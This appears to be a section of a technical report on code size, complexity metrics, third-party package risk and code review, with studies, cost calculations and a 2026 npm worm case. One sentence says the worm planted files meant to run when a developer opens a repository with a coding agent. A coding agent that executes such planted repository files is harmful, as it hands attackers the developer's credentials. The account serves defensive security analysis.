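Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021), in *Does class size matter?*, repeated the analysis on 23 systems with better statistical tests. They treated size as a mediator, a step on the path from a metric to defects. Of seven metrics, only coupling between classes was linked to defects through size consistently across systems. Results for the others depended on the system, so El Emam's finding holds up fairly well for coupling but not for every metric in every system. The tests can't settle Evanco's point about causes, because a confounder and a mediator produce the same pattern in this kind of data.

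Chowdhury and colleagues make the strongest case for complexity metrics, using about 730,000 Java methods from 47 open-source projects. They first predicted how much each method would change over time from its size alone, then added one metric at a time and checked whether the prediction improved. It did with all seven metrics. A readability score improved the fit by at least 10% in more than 80% of the projects, although that gain is relative to the fit from size alone and may be small in absolute terms.

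Some of the disagreement with Gil and Lalouche comes from the unit of analysis, because they studied whole files. Chowdhury and colleagues cite earlier work by Landman and colleagues, who found that complexity and size rise together closely in large units of code but much less so in single methods. Complexity can therefore explain more beyond size when single methods are studied. Even so, some metrics stop working as methods get longer. Nesting depth is a good guide to changes in short methods but a poor one in long methods, where a method with one deeply nested loop gets the same score as a method with two. These findings all concern how often and how much people revise code, which is part of the work of oversight but isn't a count of faults.

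A better way to find vulnerabilities may be to compare functions of equal complexity instead of treating complexity itself as the warning sign. *Leopard*, a tool for C and C++ programs, first groups functions into bands of equal complexity, using a score that adds cyclomatic complexity to three counts of loops and their nesting. Within each band, it ranks functions by signs of risky code, such as arithmetic on memory addresses, many parameters, or an "if" with no "else". It then takes the top function from every band, then the next, until it has as many as the reviewer wants. A simple function with risky memory handling can therefore make the list, even though a ranking by complexity alone would put it near the bottom.

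Du, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Leopard* on 11 programs with 600,825 functions, 698 of them known to be vulnerable. They compared it with simply ranking functions from longest to shortest. Ranking by size is a strong baseline. In a survey of 72 studies of defect prediction, Zhou and colleagues found that it matched or beat most of the sophisticated models.

| Share of functions flagged | Vulnerable functions caught by Leopard | Caught by ranking on length |
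|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29.2% | 34.3% |
| 10% | 48.7% | 47.9% |
| 20% | 74.0% | 63.7% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 78.2% |

If a reviewer can read only 5% of the functions, ranking them by length catches more vulnerable functions than Leopard does. At 20%, Leopard catches more, an average of 74%, and its list has 13.8% less code to read. These averages give a library with five vulnerable functions the same weight as Linux with 256. When all the vulnerable functions are pooled, Leopard catches about 69%. Du and colleagues also used Leopard to find 22 new bugs in real programs, eight of them vulnerabilities.

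Leopard's success suggests that what a function does, especially with memory, gives a reviewer information that its length does not. Leopard does not prove that complexity itself is dangerous. Its bands hold complexity constant but not length, so the highest-ranked function in a band may also be one of the longest.

### Coupling and architecture

Programs of similar size can differ considerably in structure, as Mozilla and Linux did, so architecture could in principle matter independently of size. The evidence that it does is somewhat stronger for coupling than for branches, but most of it concerns the work of changing code, and there is little evidence about vulnerabilities.

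In Vista, coupling was more weakly correlated with vulnerabilities than size was. The correlation was 0.17 for the number of other binaries that a binary depended on, and 0.28 for lines of code. Zimmermann and colleagues predicted vulnerabilities better when they used the names of those other binaries instead of the number. Median recall rose from about 20% to 40%, with precision at 60%. They suggested that a component's connections indicate what it does, and that some functions, such as communicating over the internet, attract more vulnerabilities. If so, cutting the number of connections would do little to prevent vulnerabilities in a component that still had to go online.

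Coupling looks more useful as a guide to maintenance. In Chowdhury and colleagues' Java data, the number of other methods that a method calls helped predict changes in both short and long methods, unlike nesting depth. In *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied programs built around a language model, where part of the logic sits in written prompts. They tested 52 metrics against the history of fixes and other maintenance in 118 components and kept the ten that were still associated with maintenance after controlling for size.

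| Metric | Correlation with maintenance, size held constant |
|---|---|
| Kinds of stored memory or state the component manages | 0.40 |
| Places where the code calls the language model | 0.38 |
| Methods the component can reach (coupling) | 0.30 |
| Share of prompt instructions with conditions | 0.27 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.06 |

The number of distinct things a component has to manage seems to matter more here than the number of branches. However, when Xu and colleagues tested their metrics on 20 components from six new projects, only the top two remained as strong, and the traditional metrics, including coupling, lost their effect. The same coupling metric had also lost its effect in the telecommunications framework El Emam studied.

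Experiments can get closer to cause and effect because researchers can give people programs that do the same job but differ in structure. El Emam and colleagues describe several that timed programmers as they changed programs with different levels of inheritance. Inheritance lets one class reuse code from another, so a reader may have to follow a chain of classes to see what happens. In one set of experiments, people changed a program with three levels of inheritance faster than a flat version. Five levels seemed to slow them down, but the difference was not statistically significant. In later experiments with Java programs, people took longer with three levels than with none. The Java researchers pointed to the number of methods a programmer has to trace to understand the task, which doesn't necessarily rise with the number of levels. Structure can affect how long a job takes, but the number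 of levels alone doesn't show which structure is easier to work with.

All of these comparisons count faults or changes, so a fault that exposes one user's wallpaper counts as much as one that gives an attacker control of the whole machine. They therefore don't measure the benefit of a design that only limits the damage, such as the microkernel system that Biggs and colleagues imagined.

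## Third-party packages: risk added and code avoided

Packages keep a program's own code short, but outsiders can change the borrowed code with every release. If the team drops a package, it has to write, test and maintain a replacement.

### How a package can cause harm

A program inherits the vulnerabilities of every package it installs. Gkortzis, Feitosa and Spinellis (2021), in *Software Reuse Cuts Both Ways*, give the example of Equifax, a credit agency. Hackers stole personal data on more than 147 million Americans from Equifax by using a known vulnerability in one of its Java packages.

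Attackers also put malicious code into packages. Some publish their own package and wait for people to install it. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that had placed eight such packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, since August 2023. Attackers can reach far more people by hijacking a popular package, because routine updates then install the malware.

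Packages also become riskier when their maintainers leave. In *The Beauty and the Beast*, Neuhaus and Zimmermann looked at DDD, a graphical front end for debugging tools. Its latest release dated from 2004, and it relied on an outdated graphics library. A quick look through the source code turned up a flaw that could let anyone able to edit a configuration file run their own commands.

Even a well-maintained package takes time to keep up to date. A new release may fix a vulnerability or change how a function behaves, so someone has to decide whether to install it and then test the program again. Putting this off leaves old faults in place, but installing every release immediately leaves no time for anyone to spot a hijacked one.

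### The chance of at least one compromise

Suppose a project names 12 packages, which bring in others until it has installed 345. Assume that each package has a 0.1% chance of being compromised by an attacker in any given year. If the packages are independent, the chance that all of them get through the year safely is 0.999^345, or 71%. For n packages that each have a yearly chance p:

P(at least one compromise) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

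| Packages counted | Chance of at least one compromise in a year |
|---|---|
| 12 (direct only) | 1.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 172 (about half) | 15.8% |
| 345 (all) | 29.2% |

A team that counted only the packages it had chosen would estimate the risk at 1.2% instead of 29%. Removing one package hardly lowers the risk. Replacing a small helper that has no dependencies of its own reduces it from 29.19% to 29.12%, while dropping a direct dependency along with 28 packages that nothing else needs reduces it to 27.1%.

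The 0.1% is only an assumption, and real packages differ widely in how well their maintainers protect them. The independence assumption is a bigger problem, because one person often controls several packages. Suppose 69 people maintain five packages each, and an attacker has a 0.1% chance of taking over each person's account and all five packages with it. The chance of at least one compromise is then only 6.7%. The expected number of compromised packages is still 0.345 a year, because attacks are rarer but hit five packages at once. Removing one of a maintainer's five packages doesn't reduce the 6.7%, because the project still depends on the same account for the other four.

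Independence also rules out contagion, in which attackers use one compromised package to take over the next.

### The ChainDrop worm of August 2026

*ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reports that on 4 August 2026 a worm, or self-spreading program, compromised 444 npm packages in under four hours and published 2,212 malicious versions. StepSecurity, the security company Likhith works for, was still updating its count that evening. Two days later, a government advisory, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), gave a lower figure of over 1,300 versions. It put the packages' combined downloads at 2 billion a month, which measures their popularity rather than how many computers the worm infected.

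The attacker first took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a data-storage package with over 150 million downloads a week. At 09:02 UTC the attacker added malware to keyv's code, and at 09:35 the project's own release system published it. Anyone who installed the new version ran a script that stole passwords and access keys from their machine. The worm then used these to publish infected versions of the victims' own packages. Eleven of the 444 packages belonged to the original maintainer, and the worm spread to the other 433 by itself. The independence assumption fails here because one account controlled many packages and each theft made the next one easier.

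Many teams had never chosen these packages. Two of the eleven, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, come with ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript code.

The infected keyv release contained the same compiled library code as the previous version. The attacker had added two files and edited the package's settings so that the malware ran during installation. The release had a valid certificate of origin because the project's real release system had built it. A reviewer who read only the library's functions would have found nothing wrong, however short and simple they were. Against this kind of attack, a team gains more by trusting fewer maintainers than by cutting lines of code.

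The attacker also planted files in keyv's repository that would run when a developer opened the repository in a common code editor or started a session there with Claude Code, a coding agent. The worm later pushed similar files into its victims' repositories.

By about 11:15, npm users who asked for the latest keyv were getting a safe version again. Only projects that installed the bad release in those 100 minutes would have received the malware from keyv itself. The 29% in the calculation is therefore the chance that attackers compromise at least one package the project uses. The chance that the project installs a bad version is lower, and some teams reduce it further by waiting before they accept new releases.

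### Which packages, and how many

Neuhaus and Zimmermann compared the 3,241 packages in Red Hat's version of Linux with the security advisories Red Hat had issued since 2000, to see how the share of vulnerable packages varied with their dependencies.

| Packages that depend on | Share with a known vulnerability |
|---|---|
| Anything or nothing (all packages) | 32.9% |
| glibc, the basic C library | 33.5% |
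| glibc and Qt, a toolkit for graphical programs | 77.4% |
| glibc, Qt and a set of display libraries | 79.4% |

A dependency on glibc made almost no difference to the share of packages that were vulnerable, but adding Qt more than doubled it. The further increase from the display libraries was not statistically significant. Packages that depended on Python were less likely to be vulnerable, while those that used security libraries such as OpenSSL were more likely to be vulnerable. This may be because programs with sensitive data attract more attackers, and removing OpenSSL would not change that.

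Neuhaus and Zimmermann also trained models to predict which packages were vulnerable using only the names of their dependencies. The models typically found about two thirds of the vulnerable packages, and more than 80% of the packages they flagged were vulnerable. This fits the result from Windows Vista, where the names of connected binaries predicted vulnerabilities better than the number of connected binaries did. Neuhaus and Zimmermann did not test whether packages with more dependencies had more vulnerabilities, although the Red Hat packages had between 0 and 96 dependencies, with a median of 4.

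Gkortzis and colleagues tested this on 1,244 Java projects by running a static analysis tool on each project's own code and on the packages it used.

| | Projects' own code | Code from packages |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 69.4 million | 246.6 million |
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 212,873 | 615,442 |
| Per thousand lines | 3.07 | 2.50 |

Packages supplied 78% of the code and 74% of the suspected vulnerabilities, so they had about 19% fewer per line than the projects' own code. These totals count a shared package once for each project that uses it, but the median density was also lower for package code. Some faults were still more common in packages, including weak hash functions, which scramble data in ways attackers can sometimes defeat. The tool flagged these about six times as often in packages. Such warnings can be wrong. A hand check of 13 findings confirmed six, rejected three and left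 four undecided.

Projects with more dependencies had more suspected vulnerabilities (a correlation of 0.77), but they also had more code. When Gkortzis and colleagues put both into one regression, an increase of one standard deviation in lines of code was associated with 0.79 standard deviations more suspected vulnerabilities, while the same increase in the number of dependencies was associated with only 0.12 more. Most of the apparent risk from having more packages therefore comes from having more code.

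Published vulnerabilities also rose with the number of dependencies (r = 0.62), but this correlation doesn't account for size. About a quarter of the packages (24.9%) had a published vulnerability, and 65% of the projects used at least one of these packages.

### Known vulnerabilities that stay in place

A published vulnerability often has a published fix, so the harm also depends on how quickly projects install the fix. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Prana, Sharma and colleagues scanned the dependencies of 450 active projects, 150 in each of three languages, after every change between November 2017 and October 2018.

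| Average per project | Java | Python | Ruby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct packages | 8.8 | 3.5 | 15.7 |
| Transitive packages | 29.6 | 7.0 | 53.2 |
| Publicly known vulnerabilities that lasted all year | 78.4% | 97.7% | 66.4% |
| Unchanged packages that had a newer version | 75.4% | 77.6% | 58.0% |
| Days to fix a publicly known vulnerability, if fixed | 145 | 135 | 99 |

The fix times are too short, because they can't exceed one year and leave out vulnerabilities that were still present at the end of the study. Severe vulnerabilities did not consistently disappear faster than mild ones, so teams don't seem to have delayed only the less important updates. Delays happened mainly because projects did not update, even when a newer version existed.

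Watching the public list of vulnerabilities isn't enough either. Prana and colleagues used a commercial scanner whose makers also search for unlisted vulnerabilities. On average, unlisted ones made up 22% of the dependency vulnerabilities it found in the Java projects and 42% in the Ruby projects.

Projects that were more popular, more active or had more contributors had no fewer vulnerable dependencies. The number of packages was a better predictor, but the pattern varied by language. The number of transitive packages predicted vulnerabilities in Java, while the number of direct packages did in Ruby. In Python, vulnerabilities rose with direct packages and fell with transitive ones. Prana and colleagues recommend cutting direct dependencies, for example by replacing several small packages with one that has a good security record.

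They did not test that advice, and their data show that projects can also improve without it. Over the year, the average Ruby project went from 63 packages to 66, while its publicly known vulnerabilities fell from 6.6 to 4.4.

### Whether the program can reach the fault

A program may use only two of a package's hundred functions. If one of the other 98 has a fault, and the two don't call it, the program never runs the faulty code. Reachability analysis checks for this by building a call graph, a map of which functions call which, and searching it for a path from the program's own code to the faulty function. If there is no path, the team can usually treat the update that fixes the fault as less urgent.

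*On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (Mir, Keshani and Proksch, 2023) analyzed about 3 million releases of Java packages, which took a large server two months. About 40% of the releases had a dependency with a known vulnerability, but only 1.2% of those, or about one in 200 of all releases, had a path to the faulty code.

Ranking vulnerabilities by raw counts can also put the wrong one first. The raw count for one flaw in jackson-databind, a package for handling data, was 233,430 affected releases, but only 1,153 of them could reach the flaw. The count for a flaw in dom4j, a less popular package, was about a fifth as high, but 1,438 releases could reach it.

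*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) examined the alerts from ordinary scanners. These scanners compare a project's list of packages with a database of known vulnerabilities, without checking which functions the project calls.

| What the researchers checked | Flagged | Reachable or confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java package releases (Mir and colleagues) | About 40% of 3 million | About 14,000 | 1.2% |
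| Alerts in Rust, Python, PHP and Ruby projects, by hand (Zhou and colleagues) | 113 | 9 | 8% |
| Alerts in 12 Go projects, by automated call analysis (Zhou and colleagues) | 121 | 31 | 26% |

These shares are not directly comparable because Mir and colleagues counted releases and Zhou and colleagues counted alerts. The hand-checked sample was also small and left out projects with 20 or more alerts. In all three, though, the raw count was at least 3.9 times the number of reachable or confirmed cases. One Ruby project had ten alerts for a large web package, nearly all about attacks over the internet, but the project used only a small part of the package, which was unrelated to those attacks.

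False alarms still cost money because someone has to check each one. If each check takes half an hour, the 113 alerts in the hand-checked sample would take more than six hours for each of the nine real problems. Zhou and colleagues cut the alerts to 42 without losing any real ones by checking which functions the projects called. That would reduce the time to just over two hours per real problem.

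A tool that finds no path to vulnerable code can be wrong, because some programs choose which function to call only while running, and static analysis may miss those calls. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) cites two evaluations of a tool that combines static analysis with test runs. In 7.9% and 11.7% of the cases with reachable vulnerable code, detection required both methods. The paper also mentions a medical records system in which static analysis classed a dependency as unused, although the system's own tests ran the vulnerable code.

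Packages can also contain faults in code that a tool does not inspect. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) identifies 39 Python packages, with over 47 million combined monthly downloads, that contain copies of compiled libraries with known vulnerabilities. For each package, the researchers wrote a short Python program that reached the faulty function. A search of the Python code alone would not have reached it.

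Reachability offers no protection against malware like ChainDrop, which ran during installation, before the program had called anything.

### When to write the code instead

The strongest argument for replacing a package is that projects often use very little of it. Mir and colleagues cite a study of Java libraries which found that, for 60% of the libraries, projects called at most 2% of the available functions. A team could write the few functions it needs and drop the rest.

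When a team replaces a package with its own code, most of the code it drops is code that it never ran. Suppose a program uses 200 lines of a 10,000-line package, and the team writes its own 200 lines instead. At the average densities that Gkortzis and colleagues measured, the whole package has about 25 suspected vulnerabilities, but the 200 lines that the program used have only about 0.5. The new code would have 0.6, so the risk from code that runs goes up slightly. The team does get fewer false alarms, fewer updates and one less package that an attacker could hijack, but it also has to find and fix every fault in the new code.

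Whether a package is worth adding depends on what it does. For example, a package might only add spaces to the front of a piece of text until it reaches a given length. A programmer can write that function in a few lines, test the awkward cases (empty text, text that is already too long) and rarely touch it again. A coding agent can write it in seconds, though someone still has to read the result. Prana and colleagues note that trivial packages like this may lack tests and bring in many dependencies of their own.

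A cryptography library is much harder to replace. A home-made version can encrypt and decrypt every test message correctly and still leak the key, for example through tiny differences in how long it takes to run. Ordinary tests check the output, so they won't reveal the leak. Finding such flaws takes specialists, who have spent years examining any widely used library.

The figures below show the difference in cost. They use the reading speed (200 lines an hour) and hourly rate ($100) from the earlier cost model, and assume a 0.1% yearly chance of a hijack and a $500,000 loss if one happens. The line counts are also invented.

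| | Text helper | Cryptography library |
|---|---|---|
| Lines to write | 20 | 50,000 |
| Cost of reading them once | $10 | $25,000 |
| Expected hijack loss avoided each year | $500 | $500 |

Even if it takes an hour or two to write, the text helper pays for itself in the first year. The cryptography library would take 50 years to recover the cost of reading it once, not counting the cost of writing it or the harm from its faults. The $500 figure is probably too high for both, since a hijack harms the project only if the project installs the bad release before it is taken down. The figure is also too high if the project keeps other packages from the same maintainer.

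Supporters of public scrutiny sometimes overstate how well it protects software. The Heartbleed flaw, for example, went unnoticed in OpenSSL from 2012 until 2014. Gkortzis and colleagues found no clear sign that Java packages used by more projects had fewer vulnerabilities, whether suspected or published. For published vulnerabilities, this may be partly because people search popular packages more thoroughly. Wide use does help once a flaw is found, because one fix then serves everyone who installs it. If a private library has the same flaw, its own team may be the only people looking for it apart from attackers.

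Gkortzis and colleagues suggest that a team with enough security expertise may do better to write its most sensitive components itself, while other teams may do better to reuse as much code as possible. Very few teams would have enough expertise to write their own cryptography.

Teams can also copy the part of a package they need into their own code. They then stop receiving the package's updates, which protects them if it is later hijacked but also means they miss later fixes. Copying therefore suits short, stable functions better than code that handles hostile input.

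Sometimes adding a dependency is the safer choice. The new maintainer of DDD wanted to replace its ageing graphics code with a modern toolkit such as Qt, and Neuhaus and Zimmermann thought this might partly be a way to hand the low-level work to a more active project. Depending on Qt was associated with a rise in the share of vulnerable packages from 33.5% to 77.4%, but switching to it could still have been an improvement for DDD, whose own graphics code had gone years without active maintenance.

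## How the size and structure of a change affect human review

Whether a team installs a package or writes the code itself, people will go on changing the program, and someone has to read each change. A large change can raise the cost of this review because the reviewer needs more time (N × e in the cost model) and may also catch a smaller share of the faults (d).

### What happens during a review

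At Microsoft, reviewers comment on a change in a tool that highlights the altered lines. The author replies, revises the code and submits it again, and the change may take two to four rounds to be ready. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird) cites a survey in which developers spent about six hours a week reviewing code or preparing it for review.

Bosu and colleagues asked seven developers to rate 145 comments on their own recent changes, to learn which comments were worth the time. The developers valued comments that pointed out a fault or a case the code didn't handle. They found little value in praise, false alarms, or questions that reviewers asked only to understand the code. Bosu and colleagues then labelled another 844 comments themselves and trained a classifier on the whole set. The classifier relied mainly on whether the change's author had later changed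 the code within a line of the comment.

Of almost 1.5 million comments from 190,050 reviews in five Microsoft projects, the classifier rated 65.5% as useful. The other 34.5% is within the usual range, since Turzo and Bosu cite earlier studies in which authors marked between 20% and 44% of reviews as not useful.

The share of review comments that were useful fell as the number of files in a change rose. Developers said that reviewing many files thoroughly takes more time and effort. Bosu and colleagues suspect that reviewers therefore skim large changes, and so raise more false alarms and ask more questions. The author of the change has to answer these, so a large change can waste both the reviewer's time and the author's.

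However, a change to 40 files may well attract more useful comments in total than a change to two, even if a smaller share of its comments are useful. The data also don't show how many faults the reviewers missed. The number of files is a rough measure of size, because renaming one function can alter a single line in each of 30 files.

Familiarity with the code made a much bigger difference than the number of files. When people reviewed a file for the first time, 32% to 37% of their comments were useful, compared with 65% to 71% for people who had reviewed it before. The share of useful comments levelled off after about five reviews. The gap may partly reflect teams continuing to send a file to the people who review it well. Still, a team that wants better reviews may gain more by choosing a reviewer who knows the file than by making the change smaller.

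### Security flaws that reviewers miss

Reviewers can miss vulnerabilities even in a small program. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Everyone reviewed the same application, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better with less code.

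*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) is a case-control study comparing code reviews that caught a security flaw with reviews that let one through. The reviews came from Chromium OS, Google's operating system for laptops, which has more than 41 million lines of code.

To find security flaws that reviewers had caught, the researchers searched the comments in 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 for 105 security-related words, then read the likely matches by hand. This left 516 reviews. To find flaws that reviewers had missed, they traced 239 security defects that developers later fixed to the 374 changes that had introduced them.

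| Type of flaw | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Wrong calculation, such as a buffer's size | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Missing or faulty checks on input | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 5% |

A reviewer can spot a dangerous function from a single line, but to spot faulty access control they have to know who can reach the code and what other parts of the program have already checked. The change itself may show little of this. If so, an architecture that keeps all permission checks in one place should help reviewers, although Paul and colleagues did not test this.

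The two groups came from separate searches, so these percentages are not the rates at which reviewers catch flaws in general. The search words may also have favoured some types of flaw. The 105 words included "race", "overflow" and "strcpy" (a dangerous function), but a reviewer who asked about a missing input check in ordinary language might not have used any of them.

Paul and colleagues then used logistic regression to see which features of a review were associated with catching the flaw. The best predictor was the number of directories the change touched. Its odds ratio was 0.76, which they interpret as the effect of one more directory. On that interpretation, one more directory would reduce a reviewer's chance of catching a flaw from 50% to 43%. Repeating this multiplication won't reliably give the effect of five or ten directories, because the effect in the model could vary with the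 number of directories.

It is harder to say whether reviewers struggled because these changes were large or because they were spread out. The numbers of lines, files and directories changed were so closely correlated that Paul and colleagues kept only directories in the model. A change of 400 lines in one directory may be easier to review than 40 lines across ten directories. Reviewers did worst on flaws that required them to understand code in several places, which suggests that spread matters.

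Surprisingly, reviewers were slightly more likely to catch flaws in files with higher cyclomatic complexity (an odds ratio of 1.12), perhaps because they slow down when code looks difficult. But complexity added only about 1% to the model's explanatory power, while the number of directories added 16%. Reviewers missed more flaws in files with many previous changes. Those files were usually long, so file size may partly explain this.

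Attention seems to matter a great deal. The odds of catching a flaw were 4.55 times as high when the change was marked as a bug fix, perhaps because reviewers were already looking for trouble. Longer reviews also caught more flaws, but the extra time may be a result of finding them, because Paul and colleagues measured from submission to the final decision, which includes the time the author takes to fix a flaw. Adding reviewers had no detectable effect, which weakens one argument for smaller code, that it would free up time for a second reviewer.

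### Whether complexity metrics track understanding

Reviewers are unlikely to find a subtle fault in code they don't understand. If a metric could predict how well reviewers would understand a change, a team would know which changes needed more review time or a simpler design.

*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) tested 121 possible metrics of how understandable code is, including line counts, cyclomatic complexity, readability scores, documentation quality and the reader's experience. The researchers recruited 63 people, most of them computer science students, and gave each up to eight Java methods from a set of 50. Readers could look up other code and search the web. When a reader said they had understood a method, the researchers hid it and asked three questions about it.

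Across 444 evaluations, none of the metrics had a medium correlation (0.3 or more) with any measure of understanding, and only one had a noticeable correlation with reading time, at 0.11. Models that combined several metrics did somewhat better, but their predictions were off by about one question in three for correct answers and by about two minutes for reading time, which averaged 2.4 minutes.

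Size may still matter, because all 50 methods had between 30 and 70 lines. Scalabrino and colleagues deliberately left out very short and very long ones. A 500-line method would surely take longer to read than a 50-line one. Within a normal range of sizes, though, understanding depended slightly more on the reader than on the method.

Readers also often overestimated their own understanding. They said they understood the method in about 69% of evaluations, but in almost three in ten of those (about 20% of all evaluations), they got at most one of the three questions right. A reviewer who approves a change is making a similar claim of understanding, usually without having to answer questions about it.

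*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) reported better results for cognitive complexity, which was not among the 121 metrics. Cognitive complexity is Campbell's score for nesting and breaks in control flow. The paper combined data from ten studies, with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations. The score correlated with how long people took to understand code and how understandable they rated it. Results were mixed for whether people answered correctly and for physical signals such as brain activity.

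In a study described by Muñoz Barón and colleagues, Peitek and colleagues scanned programmers' brains during comprehension tasks and treated reduced activity in certain areas as a sign of concentration. Programmers concentrated harder on code with more links between the places that set a value and the places that use it, and on code that scored higher on Halstead's measures, which are based on counts of operators and the values they act on. The number of lines correlated most weakly with concentration, and programmers tended to concentrate less on code with higher cyclomatic complexity. Peitek and colleagues warned that their sample was small and that they had not chosen the code to test these metrics.

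Much of the disagreement comes from the teams measuring different things. In a Java exam that Muñoz Barón and colleagues also describe, cyclomatic complexity was related to how well students worked out a program's output by hand, but not to how well they explained its purpose in plain English. Reviewers need to do both. In the cost model, cognitive complexity looks like a reasonable guide to e, the effort per line, at least on average over many readers. The evidence that it predicts d, the share of faults a reviewer catches, is much weaker, so a low score isn't a good reason to review a change less carefully.

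### Why fewer lines can take just as long

A shorter file can take just as long to review if its lines are denser. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, or one every 18 seconds. A 300-line file takes 90 minutes. If someone rewrites it in 200 denser lines that take 27 seconds each, the review still takes 90 minutes.

If a rewrite removes a fraction c of the lines and increases the reading time per line by a fraction r, the total reading time becomes (1 − c) × (1 + r) times what it was. The rewrite saves reading time only if r is less than c / (1 − c).

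| Share of lines removed | Rise in time per line that cancels the saving |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| A third | 50% |
| Half | 100% |
| 70% | 233% |

The ten-line function that decides whether a user may open a file can be written in three lines, a cut of 70%:

```python
def can_open(user, file):
    return not user.suspended and (user.is_admin or file.public
        or any(group in file.readers for group in user.groups))
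```

At 18 seconds a line, the original takes three minutes, so the short version saves time only if each line takes less than a minute. An experienced Python programmer may well manage that. But the short version is easier to get wrong. If the author puts the condition's first opening bracket right after "return" instead of after "and", the code still runs, but suspended users can open any public file. The original rejects suspended users on a separate line before checking anything else.

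Some short code is hard to check because the reader doesn't know what it relies on. Scalabrino and colleagues give a four-line example that looks up a web cookie and adds it to a request. The names are clear and there are no branches, but a reader who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the lookup might fail or return nothing. Finding out takes time that a line count doesn't reflect.

Repetition can make long code quick to read. Scalabrino and colleagues asked five developers to talk through four of the methods, and the one they understood fastest contained a lot of repetition. One developer said that repeated, neatly aligned lines helped readers skip what they didn't need to read. Another thought the repetition made the method less elegant and harder to maintain, but no harder to understand. Replacing those lines with a loop would shorten the method but might not save a reviewer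 any time.

A rewrite also has to be reviewed. Suppose a team cuts a 600-line module to 400 lines that are just as easy to read, so each later reading of the whole module takes two hours instead of three. To check that the new version does the same job, the reviewer may have to read both versions, which takes five hours. The team then needs five full readings to save as much time as the review took, and more to make up for the time spent writing the new version. That could make sense for a module that people often work on, but not for one that nobody opens.

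### Smaller changes and less code

Keeping changes small is different from writing less code, though the two are often confused. Splitting a 1,000-line change into five changes of 200 lines leaves 1,000 lines to read. It may help the reviewer concentrate and catch more problems, but it adds work because the reviewer has to work out the purpose of each change before reading it. Assume this takes 15 minutes per change, and that reviewers still cost $100 an hour and read 200 lines an hour.

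| Work submitted | Lines | Review time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change | 1,000 | 5 h 15 min | $525 |
| Five changes of 200 lines | 1,000 | 6 h 15 min | $625 |
| One change with less code | 600 | 3 h 15 min | $325 |
| Three changes of 200 lines | 600 | 3 h 45 min | $375 |

Splitting the 1,000 lines costs an extra $100. If each missed vulnerability costs $2,000, as in the earlier cost model, splitting is worthwhile if it catches at least one extra vulnerability for every 20 changes split. Writing 600 lines instead of 1,000 saves $200 on the first review and leaves later readers less code to understand. Limiting the size of each change therefore helps mainly by changing d, while limiting total code helps mainly by changing N.

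Bosu and colleagues recommend smaller, incremental changes, and they cite earlier advice that a change should also be complete. Completeness matters for security. Suppose one change adds a function that deletes a user's account without checking permissions, and the reviewer assumes that any code calling the function will check them. The next change adds a web page that calls the function, and its reviewer assumes that the function checks permissions. Each change looks fine on its own, but together they let anyone delete an account. A reviewer who saw both parts in a single, longer change would be more likely to notice the missing check.

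Paul and colleagues advise developers to avoid changes that touch many directories where possible, to allow extra time when such changes are necessary, and to use tools that help reviewers separate unrelated edits. Splitting a change helps most when it mixes unrelated work, such as a bug fix and a new feature, because the reviewer can then understand each part separately. If the parts depend on each other, anyone reviewing one part still has to keep the others in mind.

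Some changes can be kept small only if the code is structured for it. When ten modules each contain their own copy of a rule, changing the rule means editing all ten, probably in several directories. Splitting that work into ten small changes would make it harder for a reviewer to notice a missed copy. Keeping the rule in one module avoids this problem and leaves less code to read.

### Whether people understand code they wrote with an assistant

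Reviewers usually take their questions about a change to its author, who may be less able to answer them after relying on an AI assistant. Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues tested this in *More Code, Less Understanding* (2026), an experiment with 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each person did two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes, one with any AI tools they liked and one without. One task was writing new code and the other was extending an existing program, and the order varied.

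After each task, the researchers used an OpenAI model to generate questions about the code the person had just produced, such as where the program checked a certain value or why the person had chosen a particular approach. People had 20 minutes to answer without AI, but could look at their code. The researchers threw out trivial or unclear questions and marked the answers themselves.

| Median result | Without AI | With AI |
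|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed | 35% | 84% |
| Questions answered correctly | 100% | 87.5% |
| Time spent answering | 11 minutes | 14 minutes |

Martin-Lopez and colleagues found that people got far more done with AI but understood the result slightly less well. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, they estimated that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 11 points. The difference in answering time was not robust to adjusting for task order.

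The loss was much larger in the task where master's students wrote a set of tests from scratch. They scored 93% on average without AI and 55% with it. AI also helped most with this task, so people may understand least when the assistant does most of the work. But only 12 students worked on that pair of tasks, so the gap could easily be smaller or larger in a bigger group.

Despite the title, the length of the code doesn't seem to explain the loss. The model that estimated the 6-point drop with AI use also included the number of lines, which had no detectable effect on whether people answered correctly. Asking an assistant for shorter code might therefore do little to restore the author's understanding. These were small programs, some of them extensions of games with little more than 100 lines, so length might still matter in a large system.

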